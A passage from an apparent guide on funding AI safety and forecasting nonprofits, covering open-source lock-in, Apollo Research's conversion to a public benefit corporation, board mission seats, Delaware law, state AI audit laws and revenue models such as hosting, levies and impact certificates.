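Venture money can still benefit the people who use these tools. Investors put $395 million into Hugging Face, and its users got years of free hosting. By comparison, Coefficient Giving's call for AI forecasting and reasoning tools had a planned budget of $8 million to $10 million. Donors can sometimes pay for a very large free site, as they do for Wikipedia, but AI models take up far more storage than encyclopedia articles, and no donor offered to fund a hub on Hugging Face's scale.

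The same is true of much open-source code. HashiCorp's employees wrote nearly all of Terraform's code in the year before it was relicensed, and OpenTofu's contributors got that code for free as their starting point. Foster criticizes relicensing but accepts that large cloud companies often give back much less than they gain.

It can make sense for a nonprofit to use an open-source tool even if the tool won't stay open. A nonprofit that would otherwise pay $20,000 a year for similar software saves $120,000 over six years. If the company that maintains the tool then restricts the licence and switching costs $50,000, the nonprofit is still $70,000 ahead. This depends on being able to switch, so the nonprofit should check that it can while the tool is still free.

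### Checking how far a nonprofit relies on a tool

The check begins with a list of everything the nonprofit couldn't replace within a month, which should include programs, stored data, login systems and download links in published papers. Staff tend to forget things they never have to think about, so the quickest way to complete the list is to block a service for a day and see what breaks. For example, if an evaluator's tests download their questions from a hub every time they run, blocking the hub will make them fail within minutes.

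The nonprofit should then mirror what it can with a different company and keep the copies up to date. The mirror should include the program, its past versions, the other programs it depends on and the nonprofit's own data. If storage costs $600 a year and rebuilding the data would cost $60,000, the mirror is worth having as long as the chance of losing the data is above 1% a year. The nonprofit should also rerun an old test using only the mirror, because an untested copy may lack a crucial file. Some models have licences that forbid passing them on, so the nonprofit may not be allowed to share its private copies later.

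Next, someone should look up who owns the copyright and the trademark, whether contributors sign an agreement that allows relicensing, and who controls the web address where users download the program. A public promise to stay open has some value, but Redis broke its promise after six years. Nonprofits that use Hugging Face should also record its current prices, storage limits and download speeds before the sale closes. Inside the Suits suggests checking a year after closing whether people can still share models built for AMD or Intel chips on equal terms. Without earlier figures, nonprofits will struggle to show what has changed.

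The cost of a fork can be estimated as the cost of maintaining the last open version. If this takes half of an engineer's time, at $100,000 a year for that half, the nonprofit would pay $300,000 over three years alone. Ten organisations could share it for $30,000 each, less than a $45,000 commercial licence or a $60,000 switch to another tool. But if five of them drop out at the start, each remaining organisation's share doubles to $60,000. The nonprofit should ask the other users now which of them would contribute money or staff, because signing a manifesto doesn't commit them to either.

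If two tools are about equally good, the one held by a foundation is usually safer. No company alone controls the name or can change the licence, and Foster found that the forks under the Linux Foundation drew contributors from more employers than the one Amazon owned. A foundation doesn't normally pay the programmers, though, and Valkey would lose 13 of its 29 regular contributors if Amazon withdrew. Foster advises public funders to consider the risk before they support a project that one company controls. A donor could go further and offer the company a grant on condition that it first transfers the trademark to a foundation.

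## Moving nonprofit work into a company and binding it to the mission

The conditions a donor attaches to a grant normally bind only the organisation that accepts it. If a nonprofit later moves its staff and software into a company, the grant agreement may still bind only the nonprofit, which no longer does the work. Before approving such a move, a donor or board has to judge what the nonprofit gets in return and what will hold the company to the mission once investors own part of it.

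### Apollo Research's conversion

Apollo Research started in 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, funded by donations. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records one of the early grants. On 20 January 2026, Apollo announced that it was leaving the sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. Most of what outsiders know about the change comes from that announcement.

Apollo Research explained that demand for its tests and research was growing quickly, and that it would struggle to meet this demand at scale as a nonprofit. It also expected AI safety to become a large market, which it wanted to help shape. Since a nonprofit can sell tests too, the argument is mainly about raising capital to hire people before the revenue arrives. (Whether safety work should depend on that kind of money is the dispute between Ho and Hobbhahn described earlier.)

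Apollo publicly raised the possibility of a conversion when it launched in 2023, and says it was open about this with foundations throughout. A donor who disliked the idea could have refused to give, or asked for conditions. But a donor could know that a conversion might happen without knowing what price the nonprofit would get or who would control the company.

Apollo then hired an outside firm to value the nonprofit's intellectual property, and the new company bought it at that value. The announcement doesn't name the firm, the price or the items sold.

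Nine other investors joined 50Y in the seed round, including Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo didn't publish the amount it raised, but investors offered more than it accepted. That probably helped it negotiate, because a founder with more offers than they need can turn away investors who object to the mission.

The company set up a separate product team, which began with software for monitoring AI coding agents. Donors still fund some of Apollo's research and governance work. But the product team builds on what the researchers find, so a donation for research can now also make the investors' shares more valuable. A donor who doesn't want this can insist that Apollo publish the results, so that competitors can use them too.

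Apollo hadn't settled the nonprofit's future when it made the announcement, but it promised that the remaining money would serve the nonprofit's mission, for example by supporting the wider field of AI evaluation. Who decides how to spend that money matters, because if the company's managers also ran the nonprofit, they could spend it on the company's own services.

Luthien, a smaller AI safety project, announced a similar conversion early in 2026. It had joined Seldon Lab, a start-up programme that accepts only for-profit companies. It also found grants too slow, and was still waiting for the US tax authority to rule on its charitable status. Luthien contacted everyone who had supported the nonprofit and dealt with them case by case.

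Luthien didn't need to buy intellectual property from the nonprofit, because the founders had assigned their work directly to the new company. This is simpler than Apollo's sale, but it only covers work that the founders owned. An employer normally owns the code its employees write, so if a nonprofit paid people to write software, its donors should check who owns it.

### Why the company has to pay

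US law forbids a 501(c)(3) charity from letting insiders take its assets for less than fair value. For example, if donors give $5 million for a testing tool, the nonprofit's directors can't simply give the tool to a company they own, because that would turn the donation into their private wealth. An insider who breaks this rule may owe a tax of 25% of the gain, and another 200% if they don't correct the violation in time. State attorneys general, who supervise charities, can also go to court over the assets.

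Fair value is what a well-informed buyer would pay, which may be very different from what the work cost. The tool that cost $5 million might be worth $500,000 or $20 million. If the directors who approve the price have no stake in the company, rely on evidence about comparable sales or an outside valuation, and record their reasons at the time, the tax authority has to show that the price was unfair.

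Even a careful valuation can look wrong soon afterwards. If a company buys the tool for $1 million in December and investors value the company at $30 million in January, donors will wonder whether the nonprofit sold too cheaply. The investors may have paid mostly for the team and its plans, but donors may have funded the years of work that built the team's reputation. The valuer should therefore say whether the price includes the project's name and reputation as well as its code.

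The company can pay in cash or in shares. Suppose the choice is between $1 million in cash and a 10% stake, which shrinks to 6% as later investors buy in. The stake pays $12 million if the company sells for $200 million and nothing if it fails. On average, the stake is worth more than the cash if the chance of that sale is above 1 in 12, or about 8%.

That is a high chance for a venture investment. In the Correlation Ventures data described earlier, only 4% of financings returned even ten times the investment, and this stake would have to return 12 times. Smaller sales would still bring in some money, but the nonprofit might wait eight years to receive anything. If it treats money as losing 10% of its value for each year of delay, the $12 million is worth about $5.2 million today, and the chance of success has to be about 19%.

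A nonprofit that owns shares also benefits when the company does well, which creates a conflict of interest if it plans to fund the company's competitors or comment on its work. But shares can give it votes and, as explained below, the right to sue. The nonprofit could take most of the price in cash and keep a small stake for those rights.

A project that converts to a company may also lose some donors who still like its work, because charity law makes companies harder for them to fund. In a reply under *Announcing SparkWell*, a fiscal sponsor explained that as a 501(c)(3) it couldn't directly support for-profit entities. Foundations can pay companies for charitable work, but this generally takes more paperwork than a grant to a charity.

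### Counting the votes on Apollo's board

Apollo reserves the third and sixth seats on its board as mission seats. Their holders must be independent of the company and its funders, and have a mandate that lets them put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, holds the first mission seat. The board had three seats in January 2026, so the second mission seat will exist only if the board grows to six.

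The table shows how many other directors would need to vote with the mission directors, assuming that everyone attends, each director has one vote and a tied motion fails.

| Board size | Mission directors | Allies needed to pass a motion | Allies needed to block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

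So the mission directors never have a majority, and a lone mission director is weakest on a board of five. A growing company can easily reach that size, because a venture firm that leads a funding round usually gets a seat and the board often expands to make room. If Apollo's board stayed at five, it would never get a second mission director, so a future investor could keep the mission vote weak without abolishing any seats.

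A mission director who can be outvoted still has some influence. In a Delaware company, directors can inspect the books for purposes related to their role. The board can normally act without a meeting only if every director agrees in writing, so a single mission director can force a discussion. That director can also have objections recorded, or resign. A sudden resignation would worry an evaluator's clients and readers, although the director might have to keep the reasons confidential.

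Apollo didn't say in its announcement who appoints mission directors, who can remove them, or whether they can veto anything. Those powers could matter more than the number of seats. For example, two mission directors on a board of six could block a sale of the company if it required their approval. But even three might not protect the mission if the other directors could replace them at will. Apollo said it was still working on further governance mechanisms.

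### What the law requires of a PBC

Most US start-ups incorporate in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024) requires the board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. According to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026), directors legally meet this duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts, and one that at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve.

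In 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery applied these rules to the sale of a PBC for the first time. When an ordinary company sells control, its directors must generally seek the best price they can reasonably get for shareholders, under a 1986 case called Revlon. The court ruled that PBC directors don't have this obligation, as Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains. It also applied the law's lenient test to the directors' decision. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), the court suggested that the sale process would have passed a stricter test too.

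This ruling could help an evaluator stay independent. Suppose an AI developer offers $300 million for a company that tests its models, and a buyer with no AI models offers $220 million. The evaluator's board could now accept the lower offer to protect the credibility of its tests. But the same lenient legal standard would also protect the board if it took the $300 million. Shareholders normally have to approve a sale too, so investors could vote against the lower offer rather than give up $80 million.

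Users, donors and the public can't sue to enforce the duty to balance. The Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) allows such lawsuits only from shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company. For a listed company, the minimum is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Delaware Lawyer's *Peaceful Coexistence?* (2022) adds that directors owe fiduciary duties (legal duties of loyalty and care) only to the shareholders.

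A nonprofit that keeps a 6% stake could therefore bring a case that a nonprofit paid in cash could not. If each later funding round shrank its stake by a quarter, it would fall below 2% after four rounds. It would then need another shareholder to join the case. Winning would still be difficult because of the lenient test.

Outsiders may not even learn of a problem. Under the Delaware Code's *Periodic statements and third-party certification* (2023), a PBC must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders. The Code also allows stricter rules in the company's charter or bylaws, such as publishing the report or getting an outside certificate. The board and the holders of a majority of the votes can also normally remove the public purpose, unless the charter makes this harder.

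### Stronger ways to bind a company

A company that wants firmer protection can give someone more than a minority of board votes.

| Device | What it does | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | A charity chooses the company's directors | Pressure from staff or investors, or a restructuring |
| Capped returns | Profits above a limit go to a charity | Investors who refuse to invest until the cap goes |
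| Purpose trust | Independent trustees choose some or most directors | A large enough majority of shareholders |
| Founders' voting shares | Founders keep most shareholder votes | Founders who sell, leave or change their minds |
| Charter veto | A named shareholder can block certain decisions | A shareholder who gives in or sells |

From 2019, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company that took investors' money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

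In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), within three days nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, a major investor, if he didn't return. He was back two days later, with a new board. The nonprofit had full legal control throughout, but the company could hardly operate without its staff.

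In late 2024, OpenAI proposed replacing the nonprofit's control with a large shareholding. Researchers, lawyers and former employees publicly objected and appealed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI revised the plan, and the nonprofit kept control when the company became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The attorneys general also obtained terms that put the mission ahead of profit on safety and security.

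OpenAI apparently removed the caps. All shareholders now own ordinary stock that grows in value with the company, although critics point out that OpenAI hasn't published details of any remaining caps. Reuters reported that investors had made a $6.6 billion funding round conditional on removing the caps. Nonprofit control probably outlasted them because public officials had the authority to challenge its loss.

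Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which serves a goal instead of particular people. Its five trustees have no financial interest in the company, choose their own successors and elect a growing number of the company's directors, eventually a majority. That gives them much more control than two seats in six would, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has raised enormous sums since the trust began in 2023, so the trust evidently didn't deter investors. No public conflict between the trustees and the largest shareholders has yet tested the arrangement.

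Luthien's charter includes a similar arrangement. An outside "Mission Guardian Entity" may elect one director, but Luthien has postponed the appointment without setting a deadline, and the arrangement has no effect until someone fills the seat.

Luthien's founders also hold shares with seven votes each. If they own 40% of the company and everyone else has one vote per share, they control 82% of the votes. They keep a majority until their stake falls to 12.5%. This protects the mission from investors who want to change it, but it also makes it harder for investors to stop the founders from changing it.

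### Do these devices work?

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Gad Weiss doubts that structures meant to bind AI companies to a mission reliably make them serve the public, partly because formal votes are only one source of power in a start-up. Investors who pay in stages can threaten to withhold the next payment. A large technology company that supplies computing power, or a founder who can't be replaced, may also have power beyond formal votes.

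Weiss shows that even a director who cares only about the public might give in to an investor. Suppose a product would do 5 units of good as it is and 15 with an extra safety feature, but an investor will let the company fail unless it releases the product immediately. If the director refuses, the company closes and does no good. So the director releases the product without the feature, and the public gets 5 units instead of 15.

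An outside director may also understand the technology less well than the founders, even if their motives are better, and so block something safe or approve something dangerous. Weiss thinks this matters most for new and complicated technology that outsiders can't easily check.

Capping investors' returns can also give them a financial reason to oppose safety features. In one of Weiss's examples, two investors each own half of a company worth $100 million. A safety feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or lower it to $90 million. An investor without a cap gains $2.5 million on average and supports the feature. An investor whose return is capped at $50 million can't gain anything but might lose $5 million, for an average loss of $2.5 million.

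A higher cap avoids this problem but may never limit returns. The $3 million venture investment described earlier had to return $100 million, or about 33 times the money. A cap of 100 times wouldn't affect that investment, while a cap of 20 times would probably deter the fund.

Caps constrain investors even less when they want something other than profit. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture arms in which only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones, such as early access to technology. An AI developer that invested in its own evaluator might care more about lenient evaluations than dividends. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which predates its conversion, rules out such investments. Except for evaluation contracts, it bars funding from organisations Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate. That rule probably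 protects Apollo's independence better than a cap would, but it would be firmer in the charter, where later managers couldn't quietly drop it.

Weiss also thinks a PBC offers little that an ordinary company doesn't. Directors of ordinary companies can usually defend safety spending as good for long-term profits, and venture investors rarely sue founders anyway. The unusual form can also make fundraising harder. Between 2013 and 2019, Delaware PBCs received 707 investments, compared with about 50,000 venture investments overall, though this is partly because few PBCs existed. In a summary for the European Corporate Governance Institute, Weiss suggested that such structures might work better as publicity than as enforcement.

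The best argument for these safeguards is that they can be worth having even if they sometimes fail. OpenAI's nonprofit couldn't keep Altman out, but it still had legal control, which the attorneys general could later defend. Without that control, OpenAI could have restructured with much less scrutiny. Similarly, a mission director who loses a vote can delay the decision, put objections on record and make the other directors explain why they disagree.

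Weiss considers whether governments should encourage or require these structures across AI start-ups, which is a different question from the one a donor faces. The article mainly discusses companies that need billions of dollars, whereas an evaluator with modest costs, several paying clients and some donations can more easily survive an investor's refusal to pay. Weiss accepts that the structures work better when a company depends less on its investors, and when directors need to judge policy more than technical details. Deciding whether a client may cut an important finding from a report is mostly a policy judgement, which an experienced outsider can make well.

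An evaluator's staff also have informal power. If its best researchers would leave after a dishonest report, investors have a financial reason to prevent one. This is a reason to choose staff and investors carefully as well as write a good charter, which is consistent with Hobbhahn's earlier advice to founders.

Weiss's own alternative, a veto for the nonprofit, is promising for small projects. Delaware law lets an ordinary company or a PBC give a chosen shareholder a veto over specific decisions. The old nonprofit could keep one special share with a veto over a sale to an AI developer, or over removing the public purpose. It wouldn't need a majority of the board, and investors would keep control of ordinary business. Investors may pay less for their shares, because a veto over sales makes it harder to get their money back. Courts haven't fully settled how far such vetoes can restrict a board.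 The nonprofit would need its own directors and enough money for a lawyer, or its veto might go unused.

### Before approving a conversion

A donor usually has the most influence before the sale, while the company still needs consent or goodwill. The following checks would need to be adapted to the project, and a lawyer should review the answers.

- Ask why the nonprofit can't stay as it is. It might be able to sell services itself, own a subsidiary, or license its software to a company and keep the right to end the licence.
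- List everything that will move, including code, data, contracts, the name and the website. Find out who paid for each item and whether any grant restricts its use.
- Read the valuation, and check who chose the valuer and whether anyone approving the price will own shares in the company. Consider asking for an extra payment if the company is sold at a much higher price within, say, three years.
- Get a written plan for the nonprofit's remaining money. Most of its directors should have no stake in the company, especially if it might buy the company's services.
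- Count the mission votes at every board size the company is likely to reach. Ask who appoints and removes those directors, and what the board can do while a mission seat is empty.
- Write down the decisions that should need the mission directors' or the nonprofit's consent. For an evaluator, these should probably include a sale to an AI developer and any weakening of its rules on conflicts of interest.
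- Find out who could sue if the board ignored the mission, and whether they would own enough shares after two or three more funding rounds. Ask for the report on the public benefit to be public and yearly.
- Read the investors' terms as well as the charter. A right to demand repayment after five years could force a sale that no mission director wants.
- Give the proposed directors a difficult case before they take their seats. For example, the largest client threatens to leave unless the company delays a damaging report, and the company has four months of cash. Ask who would decide, what information they would get, and who outside the company would hear about it.

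## Choosing ways to earn money that reward the right work

Mission seats and vetoes can stop a few bad decisions, but a project's income affects what its staff do every week. Income is more likely to reward work that serves the mission if it meets four conditions.

- The payer gains from honest work. A hospital that plans its staffing around a forecast wants an accurate one.
- Payment doesn't depend on what the project finds. An evaluator earns the same whether it calls a model safe or dangerous.
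- No payer can end the project by leaving.
- The paid work leaves enough time and money for the unpaid work that the mission needs.

A payer can still reward quality, as in the Gujarat trial, where auditors earned more for accurate readings. But a bonus for bad news would be as harmful as one for good news. An evaluator that earned $50,000 for every dangerous flaw it reported would have a reason to call minor flaws dangerous.

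Hardly any source of money meets all four conditions, so most projects need a mix.

### Hosting, contracts and tournaments

The Ghost Foundation, a nonprofit that makes open-source publishing software, has no investors. It started in 2013 with about £196,000 from a crowdfunding campaign, and now earns several million dollars a year by running the software for people who don't want to run it themselves. Its customers notice when their websites go down, so they reward reliable software. It has thousands of customers, so no single one can end the project by leaving.

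Hosting fees also give a team a reason to leave the free version hard to install. Customers who like a forecasting program may ask for better login systems and charts while nobody pays to improve the forecasts.

A government contract can reward accuracy directly. In 2011, the US intelligence research agency IARPA began paying five teams to forecast world events and scored them on their accuracy. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project did so well that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years. But IARPA chose the questions, and its programme ended in 2015. A project funded only by that contract would have had to find other funding or close.

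METR's contract with the European AI Office is safer in this respect, because it provides only a small part of METR's income. But governments often pay after the work is done, so a nonprofit needs cash in reserve even when its contract is secure.

A tournament sponsor usually has no reason to want wrong answers. The investment firm Bridgewater has sponsored contests on Metaculus with $25,000 in prizes, partly to find people to hire, and it gains nothing from hiring bad forecasters. The main risk is that staff spend their time on sponsors' questions and neglect unsponsored ones.

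A benchmark is harder to sponsor fairly when the sponsor's own model will be tested on it, as OpenAI's was on FrontierMath. One solution would be for the benchmark's maker to take equal payments from five developers and show none of them the problems. Each developer would then have a reason to object if another got special access.

### Fees and levies

An evaluator can charge developers for tests and tell readers about the payment. Transluce would also require the developer to disclose it, including when the developer uses the results to satisfy a regulator. This helps because a developer may quote a favourable result in a document that does not link to the evaluator's report.

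Disclosure warns readers about a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. A fixed fee, paid before the test starts, at least stops the developer from withholding money after a bad result. The evaluator also needs to control its own work. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the teams now assessing it. A developer with that power could keep out a sceptical researcher even if it paid the evaluator nothing.

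There is little public evidence on what developers pay for such tests.

A levy on all developers could pay for a central pool like Gujarat's, and someone independent could assign the evaluators. If the developers had combined revenue of $200 billion a year, a 0.02% levy would raise $40 million a year, enough for 40 tests at $1 million each.

The US Food and Drug Administration already works partly like this. A company pays it more than $4 million to review a new drug application that includes clinical data, and can't choose the reviewers or get its money back if they reject the drug. But these fees fund a large part of the agency's drug reviews, and Congress must renew them every five years after the agency negotiates with the industry. Critics think this makes the agency too keen to please drug companies as a group. An AI levy could have the same weakness, so its rate shouldn't depend on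 regular talks with the developers.

### How laws create paying customers

Voluntary evaluations depend on the developer's goodwill. A law that requires audits gives evaluators customers who can't stop buying. MLex (2026) reports that in July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to pass such a law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that California's earlier safety law and New York's RAISE Act did not require audits.

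The Illinois law SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer may choose and pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

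A California law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits that a company needs to comply with state law. A second law, SB 813, lets the state designate expert organisations to verify AI systems, but according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire one.

| Law | Does it require audits? | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? |
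|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | The developer, but never according to the result |
| California AB 1405 | No | No rule | No rule, except that "reasonable compensation" is acceptable |
| California SB 813 | No | No rule | The assessed company may pay market rates, but never according to the result |

So none of the three laws takes the choice of auditor away from the company being audited. A developer in Illinois can't pay extra for a favorable report, but it can hire a different auditor next year, as Gujarat's factories could under the old system.

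Illinois could fix this fairly easily. Developers already have to pay the state a fee, and an earlier version of the bill divided the cost of administering the law among them. The state could collect audit fees the same way and assign auditors itself, perhaps from a registry like California's.

Readers get more information under the law than under most of OpenAI's agreements with evaluators. The auditor must describe its methods, its conflicts of interest and any material breaches it found. The developer must publish the report within 30 days. It may cut trade secrets and security details, but must generally describe what kind of information it cut and why. It can also restrict how auditors take notes or copy documents.

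Evaluators may get less audit work than they expect. The Illinois audit checks whether a developer follows the law and its own published safety rules. An accounting firm could do much of that with help from a few hired AI specialists. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), licensed accountants can also meet California's independence rules by following their own profession's standards. An evaluator that is good at detecting deceptive model behavior might therefore end up as an accounting firm's subcontractor.

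The market is also small. If ten developers each paid $1 million for a yearly audit, they would spend $10 million in total. That could support a few nonprofits, but the forecasting company described earlier needed $83 million of yearly revenue to satisfy its investors. The penalties are modest too. The earlier version of the Illinois bill capped them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a company with yearly revenue of $50 billion takes in $3 million in about half an hour.

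An evaluator that hopes to sell audits should check these rules before it raises money. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, so Goodfire probably couldn't audit Anthropic in Illinois. The Anthology Fund, which *Founder Toolkit* describes as a $100 million fund from the venture firm Menlo Ventures and Anthropic, also backs start-ups that make safety tools. Taking its money could cause a similar problem, though the Act doesn't define "financial interest" or explain whether an indirect stake counts. It is also unclear whether donations from a developer's employees count.

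Selling software can also disqualify an auditor. AB 1405 forbids auditors from evaluating their own work, so a company that supplies a developer's monitoring software probably couldn't audit that monitoring. A project that plans to earn money from both software and audits will have to decide which to sell to each developer.

California also weakened AB 1405's limits on auditors joining the companies they audit. An early version would have made them wait 12 months. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting a job at the company while they are taking part in the audit. Someone who hopes to work at OpenAI could therefore audit it and apply the day after finishing.

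MLex reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported all three laws but still want Congress to set national standards. Illinois lets developers comply through an equivalent federal law, so a new federal system could change which auditors get the work. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) lists who would license and pay auditors among the questions for the next Congress. Bogen, who leads AI governance work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that outside tests can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a duty to fix what the auditor finds.

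### OpenAI's money in the Alignment Project

A developer can also pay for safety work without choosing who gets the money. In February 2026, OpenAI pledged $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, a research fund set up by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI promised in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money wouldn't influence how the fund selects projects. Experts had already reviewed many of the proposals, and OpenAI's contribution let the fund support more of them.

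According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the fund gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the money. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, and several governments and philanthropic funds.

This arrangement does well on three of the four conditions. OpenAI gains from honest research because it can use the methods that work and avoid wasting time on the rest. The researchers apparently don't have to reach any particular result to keep their grants. They also proposed their own projects, so the money pays for work they already wanted to do.

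The pool does worse at helping teams survive. In February, Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that a second round would follow later in the year. The institute's website now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. No single backer has ended anyone's grant, but a team that needs money for a third year can't count on the pool either. A team could rely on a pool for that long only if the pool's backers committed several years of money in advance.

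A donor can also influence research by choosing which pool to support. OpenAI has good reasons to pay for better alignment methods. It has less reason to support an investigation of its own safety record, which an expert panel for alignment research probably wouldn't fund anyway. The institute that runs the fund also tests OpenAI's models, so it now has two reasons to stay on good terms with the company.

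DIGIT questioned how seriously the backers take the project, calling £27 million a rounding error beside the trillions going into AI development. OpenAI's pledge was less than 0.001% of the $850 billion valuation it was close to securing in a deal. The small size of the gifts doesn't make the research less useful, but a levy based on revenue would raise far more.

### Paying for results

A donor can pay for a project after it has succeeded. Impact certificates extend this idea to projects that need money in advance. An investor funds the work and gets a certificate for the good it does. If the project succeeds, a donor buys the certificate and the investor makes a profit.

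Suppose a forecasting tool costs $50,000 to build and has a one-in-four chance of being useful. To break even on average, the investor needs a successful tool's certificate to sell for $200,000. In return, the donor pays nothing for tools that fail, and can see who uses a tool before deciding what it is worth.

The early trials were small. In 2015, the researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace bought certificates for finished work such as a blog post about donation matching. In 2023, Scott Alexander and the funding site Manifund ran a trial for forecasting projects, with about $20,000 to buy successful ones. Optimism, a network that processes cryptocurrency transactions, has paid for past work on a much larger scale, though without certificates. In its third round, it gave 30 million of its own tokens, worth roughly $100 million at the time, to 501 projects. Fewer than 200 voters had to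 judge more than 600 applicants, which gave well-known projects an advantage.

These payments reward useful results instead of good proposals. But a certificate can't be worth less than zero, so investors can lose only what they paid for it, however much harm the project does. For example, a tool might have a 50% chance of doing $1 million of good and a 50% chance of doing $3 million of harm, perhaps because it helps criminals. On average, it would do $1 million of harm. If the certificate sells for $200,000 in the good case and is worthless in the bad case, an investor who pays $50,000 for it still makes $50,000 on average. A donor can reduce this problem by refusing to buy certificates for projects that looked dangerous at the start, even if they turned out well.

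The other problem is that investors need to trust the donor to pay. A team with savings can take that risk, but most small nonprofits would still need a grant.

### Endowments, loans and funds that give away profits

An endowment is invested money that helps pay for a project every year. A project that spends 4% of its endowment annually needs $20 million to get $800,000 a year. The Wikimedia Endowment, which supports Wikipedia, passed $100 million in 2021, and 4% of that would cover only a small part of Wikipedia's costs.

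An endowed project doesn't have to please a payer, so it can publish whatever it finds. But it can also keep doing useless work for decades, and donors may prefer to spend the $20 million now. If donors give shares in AI developers, an endowed evaluator would need to sell those shares before it could audit those companies in Illinois.

A loan repaid from revenue could suit a small software business that will never be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose a lender provides $500,000 and takes 10% of hosting income until it has received $750,000. Repayment would take almost 19 years if hosting income were $400,000 a year, but only five if it were $1.5 million. The lender wants the business to grow, but needs much less growth than a venture fund does and has no further claim once the loan is repaid.

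Such lenders are hard to find. The US fund Indie.vc let companies use revenue to buy back most of its stake, typically for up to three times the investment. It stopped making new investments in 2021 because large institutions weren't interested enough in backing it. A foundation that wants the software to exist, and would otherwise have made a grant, is a more likely lender.

Some investors make ordinary investments and give the profits to nonprofits. *Founder Toolkit* lists two that support AI safety this way: Jaan Tallinn's fund Metaplanet and the Astera Foundation, which also makes grants directly. It gives no figures for how much either has donated.

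The nonprofits that receive this money don't have to sell anything, so it can pay for public warnings and basic research. But they have to wait for the investments to succeed. If a donor invests $20 million in 2026 and triples it in ten years, nonprofits get $60 million in 2036 but nothing before then. If the investments are in AI companies, they may also lose their value at the same time as other donors' AI shares.

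### A $2 million budget

A hypothetical nonprofit makes open-source forecasting software, publishes forecasts and tests AI models. It earns $2 million a year from four kinds of payer. After covering the cost of delivering each contract or sale, it spends the rest on free software, public forecasts and tests that nobody has paid for.

| Source | Income | Cost of the paid work | Left for public work |
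|---|---|---|---|
| Three donors | $800,000 | $0 | $800,000 |
| Government contract | $500,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Hosting | $400,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Disclosed evaluation fees | $300,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $2,000,000 | $800,000 | $1,200,000 |

The donors provide 40% of the income but two-thirds of the money for public work. Hosting brings in half as much as the contract and the evaluation fees combined, yet it pays for more public work than the two together. A board that looks only at income would miss this and might spend its time seeking another contract.

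The three donors give $400,000, $250,000 and $150,000. They share the mission, but they can't easily tell good work from bad, so the nonprofit should let outsiders check its forecasts and methods. If the nonprofit gets each grant in advance, a donor who dislikes a report can't take the money back. Losing the largest donor would cut public work by a third without closing the nonprofit. If all three left, it would still have $400,000 a year for public work.

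The government contract pays for forecasts of disease outbreaks. The agency benefits from accurate forecasts, but an official may not welcome a forecast that the agency's own plan will fail. The contract should therefore pay a fixed amount, or a bonus based only on accuracy. If the agency cancels, the nonprofit loses $500,000 of income, but its money for public work falls by only $100,000, provided it can quickly move the staff to other funded work or let them go. If that takes six months, the nonprofit must cover $200,000 in salaries and $50,000 in lost surplus, so it needs at least $250,000 in reserve. The contract could also occupy its best forecasters, but a right to publish their forecasts would let the public use them.

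Hosting comes closest to meeting all four conditions. The nonprofit has 40 customers who each pay $10,000, so none has much power over it. They benefit from reliable software and don't care what the nonprofit publishes about AI. But large customers will ask for extra features, and the board should limit how much of the engineers' time those requests can take.

The evaluation fees need the most protection. One developer buys two tests at $100,000 each, and another buys one. If the larger client leaves after a harsh report, the nonprofit loses $200,000 of income, but only about $33,000 of that would have funded public work. This is a reason to charge little more than the tests cost. A surplus of $80,000 per test would pay for more public work, but the nonprofit would lose much more of that funding if the client left. Low prices don't protect the staff who run the tests, so the nonprofit should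 be ready to move them to unpaid evaluations for a few months.

Before agreeing on a price, the nonprofit can find out whether a developer wants an honest test or just reassurance by asking for the right to publish the results.

### Replacing the grants with venture capital

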